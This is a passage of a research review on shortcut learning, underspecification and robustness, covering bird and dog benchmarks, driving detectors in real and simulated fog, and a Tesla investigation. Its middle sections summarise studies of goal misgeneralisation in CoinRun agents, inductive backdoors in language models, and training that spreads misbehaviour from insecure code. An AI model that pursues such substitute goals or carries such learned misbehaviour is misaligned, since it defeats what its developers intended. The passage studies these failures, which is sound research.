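| Ordinary, with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 87.4% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |

GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss. DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of pictures from each group. Without the 240 pictures that break the pattern, both methods did worse than ordinary training.

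Roder and Schweighofer's own method reached 92.2% in the worst group without any such pictures. It cuts out each bird, fills the hole in the background and pastes the bird onto other backgrounds. The method required rough outlines of the bird in 287 pictures. As in the causal proofs, a person also had to specify beforehand what was irrelevant, in this case the background.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a harder test, with 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, all made by an image generator. In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own setting during training. For example, 97% of the bulldogs in one training environment and 87% in another are in the desert. The rest are on a beach, where all the breeds appear. At test time, every bulldog is on dirt, where only labradors appeared in training.

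In the many-to-many version, pairs of breeds share pairs of settings. In training, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis on mountains and in deserts. The test then swaps the settings between the two pairs of breeds. A small network with ordinary training scored 72.2% on the easy one-to-one version and 47.0% on the hard many-to-many version. Its average over all six versions was 63.1%, compared with 71.9% for the best of the other five methods and 60.6% for invariant risk minimisation.

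The prompts for the image generator also included rain, fog and bright sun at random. So these networks had seen dogs in several kinds of weather, but they still used the setting as a cue.

Cars are no easier to classify. Roder and Schweighofer made a similar dataset of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 9.5%. Swapping backgrounds raised it to 87.2%.

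A planted cue can mislead only a model that trained on it. Without any training on Spawrious, CLIP, an early web-trained model, had worst-group accuracies of 80% to 92% on the benchmark's many-to-many dog images, but only 31.5% on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that the web contains many pictures of dogs, without a strong link between breed and setting. Web pictures probably did link types of bird to settings, since people photograph ducks on ponds. A good score on Spawrious therefore doesn't mean that a web-trained model generally ignores backgrounds.

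### Removing one shortcut of several

Real pictures usually contain more than one shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Their UrbanCars pictures contain two planted cues, the background and an object that tends to appear with the car.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simple linear model to work out when this happens. If a feature agrees with the label in a fraction p of the training pictures, its salience is log(p/(1 − p)). The model's score for a picture is the salience of the core feature, plus the saliences of the shortcuts that agree with the label, minus those of the shortcuts that disagree. The model answers correctly if the score is positive. Training on pictures in which a shortcut varies at random removes that shortcut from the sum.

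Suppose the car's shape agrees with the label in 88% of the pictures, the background in 95%, and the object in 82%. Their saliences are then about 2, 3, and 1.5.

| Test picture | Score with both shortcuts | After training to ignore the object | After training to ignore the background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cues agree with the label | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
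| Only the object misleads | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Training the model to ignore the object makes it fail when only the background misleads, because the object had been compensating for the background. The model gives the background the same weight as before. So when a network handles one cue worse after another is removed, the reason may just be that the removed cue happened to offset the remaining one, even if the network relies on the remaining cue no more than it did before.

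Alavi proved that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even if it harms some individual group. Removing only some of the shortcuts is enough if the core feature outweighs all the remaining ones combined, which is why removing the background was sufficient here.

Alavi also trained deep networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. As predicted, the networks became less accurate on some groups, while their worst-group accuracy did not fall.

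Training on edited pictures has its own danger, because an automatic editor that changes the background may also damage the animal. In a simulation of the linear model with otherwise error-free data, one damaged example among 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. The remaining shortcut had never been wrong in training, so the model could fit the damaged example by dropping the core feature. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, made the model tolerate some of these errors.

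The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that all such tests can confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, but not that it uses relevant features instead. A network that passes Waterbirds might have switched from the background to some other cue that nobody planted.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the remedy

A developer who wants to remove a shortcut can't simply choose the method that leads on a well-known benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. DFR was best on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in different contexts. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

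Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. A model trained in the ordinary way should do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no gap to fix. Different methods should get different scores. Benchmarks that measure similar things should also rank the methods similarly.

To decide which benchmarks measure similar things, they trained one model in the ordinary way and another that gave more weight to pictures from small groups. They then calculated

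K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model)].

A high K means the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, and 1.32 for Waterbirds. For NICO++ it was −0.47, meaning that reweighting made predictions for the worst group worse. NICO++ is difficult, but apparently not because of the shortcut. That would explain much of its disagreement with Waterbirds.

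ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, failed all three requirements. With ordinary training, the standard deviation of accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 percentage points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds.

Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for one's own data and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This approach did best in five of eight trials, including one tie, but the gains over the method with the best average were only 0.2 to 2.2 points. In one of the other trials, it lost 3.6 points. Calculating K also requires labels for the suspected shortcut, so it can't help with a cue that nobody has noticed.

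### Do methods that avoid shortcuts help with other shifts?

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether methods that help with one kind of distribution shift also help with others. It compared 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using more than 100,000 models. A method that improved accuracy under one kind of shift tended to improve it under the others, even if its designers had intended it for only one.

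The study used the three shifts that Wiles and colleagues defined (spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen values), separately and in every combination. For example, a training set of simple shapes might show each shape in only one colour and also leave out purple backgrounds.

Five datasets allowed this kind of control, over factors such as colour, size, lighting, viewing angle and hair style. The other three contained wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue samples, which differed naturally between places, dates or hospitals. None of the planted shifts involved fog or other weather.

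Spurious correlation was the hardest shift, and adding another shift to it hardly reduced accuracy further. The table gives average accuracies, with and without pretraining on ImageNet.

| Method | Controlled data, no pretraining | Controlled data, pretrained | Natural data, no pretraining | Natural data, pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training (ResNet-18) | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
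| Augmentation (four methods) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Shortcut removal (three methods) | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Worst-case training (two methods) | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |

Pretraining, which doesn't specifically target shortcuts, added 19 points to ordinary training on the controlled data, far more than any of the methods designed to remove them. Those methods helped a little without pretraining and reduced accuracy with it.

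Jeon and colleagues infer the association between shifts from each method's average gain under each shift, and they don't give a correlation coefficient. The gains could have a common cause. Most of the controlled training sets had only 49 to 1,600 pictures, so anything that helped a network learn more from a few examples would probably help under every shift. Augmentation even raised accuracy when training and test conditions were the same. The study therefore doesn't establish that making a network avoid a shortcut causes it to cope with unseen values, or the reverse.

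Whether avoiding shortcuts goes with robustness also depends on the kind of shift. Fog can obscure a shape's outline, but a new colour leaves it intact. When Ying and colleagues corrupted the objects but kept the backgrounds informative, avoiding shortcuts tended to conflict with robustness.

Augmentation can also help with one problem while worsening another. Jeon and colleagues found it the most effective approach overall, but in Roder and Schweighofer's tests, heavy augmentation halved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without the small groups. On the easy one-to-one version of Spawrious, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 31.6%. The augmentation blended or cut up pictures and altered their colours. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that this made the networks rely more on backgrounds, but they did not test the explanation.

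### An agent that runs past the coin

A classifier that uses the wrong cue gives a wrong answer, but an agent that does so can skillfully cross an unfamiliar video game level while ignoring the item it was supposed to collect.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically. (The paper is a later version of *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.) The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10, only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, but in the test the researchers placed it randomly.

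The agent still dealt with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Its *capability* was robust to the change, but its *goal* was not. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The training levels varied greatly, but the agent still failed because running right led to the coin in all of them. This is underspecification again, because "reach the coin" and "go right" worked equally well in training. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was also enough for agents to cope with coins anywhere.

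A success rate can hide an agent's reliance on a misleading cue. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agent had learned instead. Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them, which suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there, so the actor had learned a different substitute for the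 coin than the critic had.

To separate the two kinds of failure formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summing over possible goals R;

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summing over policies d that need not have a goal.

Here η is the probability assigned to each goal or policy beforehand. If the reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device on average, the agent is competently pursuing some other goal. In a small grid world, −log p_agent was 14.1 and −log p_device was 30 for a path to the goal's old location. For a policy that got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, so the explanation without a goal fitted better. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and its result depends on which goals someone thought to include.

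Other games show that the replacement goal is hard to guess. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour in mazes with different objects.

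Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Using a single score per object for each agent, they could predict with 89.7% accuracy which object of an unseen pair the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences in new situations were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this.

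Goals from the first stage also persisted after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as shape, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably, so an agent's last training task is not enough to predict what it will pursue elsewhere.

### What language models learn from ambiguous data

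Training data for language models can be ambiguous in the same way, because two behaviours can fit every training example and differ elsewhere. Sometimes the model learns the broader one. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes a model trained to give outdated names for bird species. It could have learned to use old names only for birds, but it began to respond as if it were the nineteenth century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. According to *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, such effects are hard to predict from the training data alone.

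Other effects weaken as questions move away from the training topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports this pattern in the political answers of a model trained on liberal or conservative conversations, though the training still affected the model's results on a test of gender bias.

*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that a model may also learn the narrower behaviour. If all the training prompts share a phrase or a fixed format, the model may behave in the new way only when that pattern is present. A tester who uses the same format would then overestimate how far the behaviour spreads, while a tester who changes the format would underestimate how well the model learned.

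Small details of the training data can decide which of two rules a model learns. Suppose that every training prompt has a tag requesting English, and every answer is in English. The model could learn to obey the tag or to always answer in English. When researchers trained a Qwen model this way on another model's answers, it answered in English even when the tag requested Spanish. But when the training tags requested Spanish and the answers were in Spanish, the model obeyed a tag requesting English. It also obeyed the tag after training on a mix of English, French and German tags. As with the coins, varying the relevant factor removed the ambiguity, though varying the tags only between English, British English and Scottish English did not.

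Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an extreme case on purpose. They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of multiple-choice questions. They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After this stage, the model responded as each character about half the time.

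They then rewarded correct answers only when the question had label A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Rewarding label B instead had the opposite effect. Accuracy under the unrewarded label also fell to zero in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

An idealised calculation explains why. Suppose that the model follows policy i with probability wᵢ, proportional to e^ηᵢ, and that this policy earns an average reward rᵢ in training. If training adjusts only the ηᵢ, they change at the rate

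dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where r̄ is the model's average reward. Policies that earn less than the best reward eventually disappear. If two policies both earn the best reward, the one that started with the higher probability grows faster, and its advantage increases. Reward doesn't choose between a good policy and a bad one that behaves identically in training, so the starting point decides.

More rounds of training may not solve the problem. In another experiment, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 made the model answer questions from each of those years, but its accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. The 2027 result was unavoidable because Barzdukas and colleagues had given the model no policy that answered questions from that year. They present their models as proof that such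 failures can exist, and the experiments do not show how often ordinary training produces them.

### Does good behaviour generalise as readily as capability?

Researchers disagree about whether robustness implies being right for the right reasons, partly because training tests an agent's skills and goals differently. An agent that misjudges a jump loses reward in almost any level, so training on varied levels keeps correcting its skills. But an agent that runs right instead of towards the coin loses no reward until somebody moves the coin away from the right end of the level.

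Langosco and colleagues find this worrying. They argue that goal misgeneralisation requires both training varied enough to teach robust skills and a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. They think most real tasks meet both conditions. These conditions don't guarantee a failure, but the outcome then depends largely on inductive bias, and a substitute is often easier to learn than the intended goal. A capable agent with the wrong goal can also do more harm than one that gets stuck.

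There is some reason for optimism, because language models have already read a great deal about honesty and kindness. A few examples of good conduct might bring out a general disposition to behave well, just as a few bird names led a model to respond as if it were living in a past century. But bad conduct can spread in the same way. The paper reporting the bird experiment describes it as an instance of the same phenomenon as an earlier finding, in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave much more widely.

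The coin experiments suggest that goals do not inherently generalise worse than skills. Once the coin was somewhere other than the end of the level in 2% of levels, the intended goal generalised much better. Finding equivalent examples for honesty is harder, because the developer has to think of situations in which honest behaviour and its substitute differ, and be able to tell which one the model has shown.

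## Do simulated conditions predict real ones, and real weather above all?

Simulated conditions only partly predict real ones, and simulated fog has been less predictive than simulated snow. This matters because most experiments so far used pictures that researchers altered or created on a computer. Software can add fog to a photograph in a fraction of a second, while a test crew may wait months for real fog. But if different networks do well in simulated and real fog, a developer who relies on the simulation may choose the wrong network.

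### Separating robustness from accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. It calls a shift *synthetic* if it comes from modifying existing pictures, as in ImageNet-C, and *natural* if the pictures are unmodified. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and sets of video frames.

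As ResNet-50 and AlexNet showed on ImageNet-C, the network with the higher score under a shift may not be the more robust one. To take ordinary accuracy into account, Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness*:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift. The function β predicts accuracy under the shift from accuracy on the standard test alone. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a curve to the scores of 78 models trained in the ordinary way.

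For example, suppose ordinary models that score 60%, 70% and 80% on the standard test usually score 48%, 58% and 69% in fog. Three training methods start from the same model.

| | Standard test | Fog | Expected in fog | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 70% | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| After method A | 80% | 70% | 69% | 1 |
| After method B | 70% | 64% | 58% | 6 |
| After method C | 60% | 54% | 48% | 6 |

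Method A produces the best score in fog, but nearly all of the gain comes from making the model better in general. Method C matches method B in effective robustness but leaves the model worse in fog than before. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change a method makes to accuracy under the shift. It is 12 points for method A, 6 for B and −4 for C.

*Adversarial training*, which trains networks on inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes, gave a result similar to method C's. One test scored each network on whichever of several neighbouring video frames it did worst on. On one of the two video collections, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

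On ImageNetV2, the standard score predicted accuracy under the shift almost perfectly. Several networks had substantial effective robustness to simulated corruptions but little or none on ImageNetV2, and the correlation between the two kinds of robustness was only 0.24. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million pictures did slightly worse than its standard score predicted.

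Some simulated effects, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted accuracy on the new datasets better than others. But networks trained on those effects gained no substantial effective robustness on these datasets. A simulation can therefore be useful for comparing networks even if it is little use for training them.

None of this tested performance in real weather. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, so there was little reason to expect a network that copes with simulated fog or noise to do better on it. Taori and colleagues' negative result is about the average over many corruptions, and they allow that particular simulations might predict particular natural shifts.

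### Real blur and French shop fronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and compared the results with those for ImageNet-C's simulated blur. Larger networks, pretraining on more data, varied augmentation and self-attention (which helps a network relate distant parts of a picture) all helped on both ImageNet-C and the real blurry photographs.

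The group also questioned ImageNetV2 as a test of natural robustness. They cited an estimate that much of the accuracy drop on it comes from statistical biases in how the dataset was built. By that estimate, correcting for these biases would reduce the drop from 11–14 points to 3.6.

Another of their test sets, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A standard network misclassified 63.9% of them. AugMix with DeepAugment, the combination that also did best on Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions, reduced the error to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed (7.9% before and 8.0% after), so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. Taori and colleagues examined the same combination and calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. The two groups agree on this result but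 drew different conclusions about simulated tests.

The same methods failed when the pictures came from a different country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from pictures of North American shop fronts. The error rate was 27.2% on similar pictures, 28.6% on pictures taken with an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France. Four kinds of augmentation left the error rate on the French pictures between 55.4% and 59.3%.

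Hendrycks and colleagues overstated their findings when they called them a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Blur was the only simulated corruption they compared with its real counterpart, and they did not test real fog or snow. But both groups' results make sense if a simulation predicts the shifts it resembles. Simulated blur looks like real blur, but no mixture of noise and colour changes reproduces the differences between an American pharmacy and a French one.

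### Which scores predict performance elsewhere

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on other datasets, producing more than 31,000 networks. They then tested each one on new datasets with the same classes but from a different source. The results across 172 pairs of familiar and new datasets showed four typical patterns.

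| Accuracy on familiar and new data | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Both rise together | Clip art, then sketches |
| Networks that do equally well on the familiar data differ widely on the new data | Sketches, then photographs |
| All networks do badly on the new data | Infographics, then quick drawings |
| No clear relation | Wildlife at one location, then at another |

The second pattern is underspecification, because the familiar data can't tell the networks apart.

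Wenzel and colleagues never found that accuracy on new data systematically fell as accuracy on familiar data rose. Makar and D'Amour's chest X-rays did show such a trade-off, but the researchers had deliberately reversed the link between sex and pneumonia. Wenzel and colleagues suspect that these trade-offs are uncommon in test sets not designed to produce them.

They also asked which score a developer should use to predict accuracy on new data. Among the scores that need only one dataset, ordinary accuracy was best. Accuracy on simulated corruptions also correlated strongly with accuracy on new data, but it added little once they had adjusted for ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on a further real dataset was more informative than either. (Corruption scores were more useful for networks that had trained on artificial data, such as clip art or simulated scenes, and then met real data.)

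Their augmentation results suggest that simulated gains carry over only partly to real shifts. With full training sets, augmentation improved accuracy by 6.6 points on simulated corruptions but by 2.0 points, less than a third as much, on new real datasets. On familiar data, it improved accuracy by 0.1 points.

If the same holds for weather, a developer should be able to predict performance in real fog better from real pictures of rain and snow than from simulated fog. Few of the 172 pairs involved weather, though, so this needs evidence from real roads.

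### Simulated weather and real driving scenes

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) directly compares simulated and real conditions for segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. All of the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes. The researchers applied ImageNet-C's 15 effects to Cityscapes pictures at the middle severity, and compared the networks' scores on these pictures with their scores on ACDC, which contains real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

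| Simulated effect | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The squared correlations show that a straight-line relation with scores on simulated snow accounts for 75% of the variation in scores on real snow, but the equivalent share for fog is only 12%. Simulated frost, which lays a picture of ice over the scene, predicted scores on real fog better than simulated fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness effect makes pictures brighter.

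One likely reason for the failure in fog is distance. A standard model of fog, Koschmieder's law, gives the colour I of a pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd),

where J is the colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β measures the fog's density. Suppose that visibility is 150 metres, in the sense that 5% of an object's contrast remains at that distance. A pedestrian 20 metres away then keeps 67% of their contrast, while a car 100 metres away keeps 14%. ImageNet-C's fog takes no account of distance, so it veils both of them alike. A network that copes with an evenly faded picture may still miss the distant car.

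Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that simulated corruptions can replace collecting real pictures for this purpose. That conclusion is hard to accept for fog. Even the higher correlations need care, because the researchers compared raw scores without adjusting them for ordinary accuracy, and some networks may be better than others in all conditions. A correlation also concerns the order of the networks, not the size of their losses. If every network lost 10 points in simulated snow and 40 in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect.

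### Detectors that trained only on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (November 2026) used no simulated conditions. They trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people in 12,424 clear daytime pictures, then tested them on ACDC's pictures of fog, rain, snow and night. They scored the detectors by *average precision*, which reflects both missed objects and false detections, averaged over the four classes. The table gives each detector's loss as a percentage of its score in clear weather.

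| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv8n | 0.0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 0.0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that fog barely affected four detectors that had never trained on it. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, 68.8% against 68.2%. The table lists this as zero loss because the researchers' formula doesn't count gains.

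The clear pictures came from BDD100K, which shows American roads, and the others from ACDC, which shows European ones. The collections differ in their cameras, streets and vehicles as well as their weather. Fog is very unlikely to have made the traffic easier to see, but ACDC's scenes may be easier for other reasons, which could hide a real loss from fog. Clear pictures of the streets in ACDC would have been a better baseline.

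Some classes were also very small, which is a problem because each class contributes a quarter of the score. The foggy pictures contained only 23 buses, compared with 2,134 cars, and the night pictures had 57 buses and 22 trucks. We can recalculate YOLO11m's losses using only its scores on cars and people, which were much more common.

| YOLO11m's loss | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
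| All four classes | 0.0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Cars and people only | 4.8% | 13.5% | 4.1% | 27.2% |

Night is still the worst condition, but the loss is about half as large, and most of the loss in snow disappears. Fog, by contrast, now looks worse, because all five detectors lost between 9% and 13% of their score on people, a loss that the results for buses and trucks had hidden. Scores on cars barely fell in fog, except DETR's, which fell 11%. DETR's percentages mean less than the others because it scored only 28% in clear weather.

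The study also measured how well each detector's confidence matched its accuracy. The average mismatch stayed at or below 0.03 in all weather for the three YOLO detectors. For Faster R-CNN, it rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and for DETR, from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Confidence that matches accuracy could help a car decide when to slow down, even if its detector misses more objects than usual.

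Like any weather test, this one doesn't reveal whether the detectors relied on the cars or on the road beneath them.

### Withholding a kind of weather

Researchers can test a detector on unseen weather by leaving that weather out of the training data. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, using detectors that combine *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light, and radar, whose longer waves pass through fog and snow more easily. They used K-Radar, a collection of drives in seven real weather conditions, training on normal weather, rain and sleet and withholding the other four. The table shows average precision for L4DR, an existing detector. The first score depends on whether the detector places a car correctly on a map of the road, and the second also takes the car's height into account.

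| Condition | In training? | Map position | Full 3D position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Yes | 68.3% | 44.7% |
| Rain | Yes | 68.2% | 43.6% |
| Sleet | Yes | 56.0% | 36.5% |
| Overcast | No | 80.4% | 49.9% |
| Fog | No | 81.3% | 36.7% |
| Light snow | No | 74.8% | 29.6% |
| Heavy snow | No | 31.7% | 21.9% |

The detector scored better on map position in fog, which it had never trained on, than in the normal weather it had trained on. On the full 3D score, it did better in normal weather. The drives evidently differed in more than weather, for example in traffic or type of road. Comparing two detectors within one row is therefore safer than comparing rows.

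Li and colleagues made such comparisons for their own method, which uses the radar signal to adjust the lidar features until they resemble those from normal weather. This is a form of the robustness by exclusion that Jaiswal and colleagues hoped for. Averaged over the four withheld conditions, the method beat L4DR by 3.8 points on map position and 7.7 points on full 3D position, but it reached only 35.9% on map position in heavy snow. An adjustment learned from rain and sleet thus carried over to other weather, but it could not make up for what heavy snow does to the lidar signal.

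K-Radar has no severity labels for most weather, so Li and colleagues also simulated fog, snow and wet ground at three levels of severity. They trained detectors on normal weather plus some of the light simulated conditions. These are L4DR's scores for map position.

| Simulated test (light, medium, heavy) | Trained on light fog, snow and wet ground | Trained on light fog only |
| --- | --- | --- |
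| Fog | 65.6%, 44.4%, 35.1% | 64.4%, 41.0%, 31.5% |
| Snow | 34.2%, 36.0%, 34.2% | 21.4%, 21.9%, 22.4% |
| Wet ground | 73.5%, 67.2%, 67.1% | 72.2%, 64.6%, 69.1% |

Training on light snow raised the scores at all three levels of snow by 12 to 14 points, and training on light fog did not match that gain. It made little difference on wet ground, where the detector already did well. Training on light fog also did not prepare the detector for heavy fog, where it scored about half as high as in light fog.

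Training on simulated light snow had helped considerably with simulated heavy snow, but real light snow prepared L4DR for real heavy snow no better than rain and sleet did. When Li and colleagues trained L4DR on real normal weather and light snow, it scored 30.6% in real heavy snow. The version trained on rain and sleet instead scored 31.7%. This may be partly because sleet resembles snow more than fog does. The simulated severity levels also look unrealistic, since L4DR did equally well in light and heavy simulated snow, whereas its score in real snow that it had not trained on fell from 74.8% in light snow to 31.7% in heavy snow.

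Simulated weather was still somewhat useful as training data. Li and colleagues tested the detectors trained on it in K-Radar's six kinds of real adverse weather. L4DR averaged 50.6% after training on light fog alone and 56.1% after training on all three light effects. The version trained on real rain and sleet averaged 65.4%, though its training data included two of the six conditions. All three versions scored 67% to 68% in normal weather.

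### Training on simulated fog

The gap between simulated and real fog is larger for cameras. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) simulates fog using Koschmieder's law and an estimate of the distance to every point in the picture, so its fog avoids the main fault of ImageNet-C's. The researchers added this fog to about 270,000 clear pictures in two versions, one with a visibility of 150 metres throughout and the other with a mix of five levels from 50 to 300 metres. They trained the same type of detector on each version and on the clear originals.

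| Training pictures | Clear test | Simulated fog, 150 m | Real fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 33.5% | 26.4% | 6.5% |
| Fog at 150 m | 29.3% | 31.9% | 6.3% |
| Fog at five levels | 30.8% | 31.9% | 5.9% |

Training on simulated fog raised average precision by 5.5 points in simulated fog but did not improve it in real fog. A developer who saw only the third column of this table would have concluded that the problem was largely solved.

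The very low scores in the last column can't be due to fog alone. The 1,140 real pictures came from another dataset, with different places and cameras. A detector trained on real foggy pictures from that dataset scored 25.5% on a held-out part of it. So the other detectors probably lost most of their accuracy because the dataset was new to them, and with scores this low, even a useful adaptation to fog might not have shown. Mohamed and Huang, using an older fog simulation, also found that training on clear pictures and training on foggy ones led to almost equal scores in real fog.

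Mohamed and Huang then trained detectors on simulated fog first and real fog afterwards. With the usual settings, these detectors scored 23.6% to 24.9%, slightly worse than the 25.5% from training on real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times as high, which lets the network change more at each step, they reached 25.7% to 26.7%. This gain of at most 1.2 points may overstate the benefit, because Mohamed and Huang compared several learning rates for these detectors on the test pictures but kept a single baseline score for the detector trained only on real fog.

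A realistic appearance was a poor guide to a simulation's value. Twenty-two people compared the new fog simulation with the older one and judged the new one more realistic in 93% of 440 comparisons. Yet detectors trained on either one did about equally well in real fog. Agnihotri and colleagues saw the reverse with snow, where the simulation looked unlike real snow to people but predicted the networks' scores well. A simulation's value depends on whether it interferes with the features a network uses, which people can't judge by looking at the picture.

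### Crashes in fog, glare and dust

Cars already on the road provide evidence about real weather that no dataset can, but this evidence is much harder to interpret. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, after four crashes in poor visibility. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars at the time, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华社). NHTSA later opened a separate investigation into traffic violations such as running red lights, based on 58 reports, including 14 crashes.

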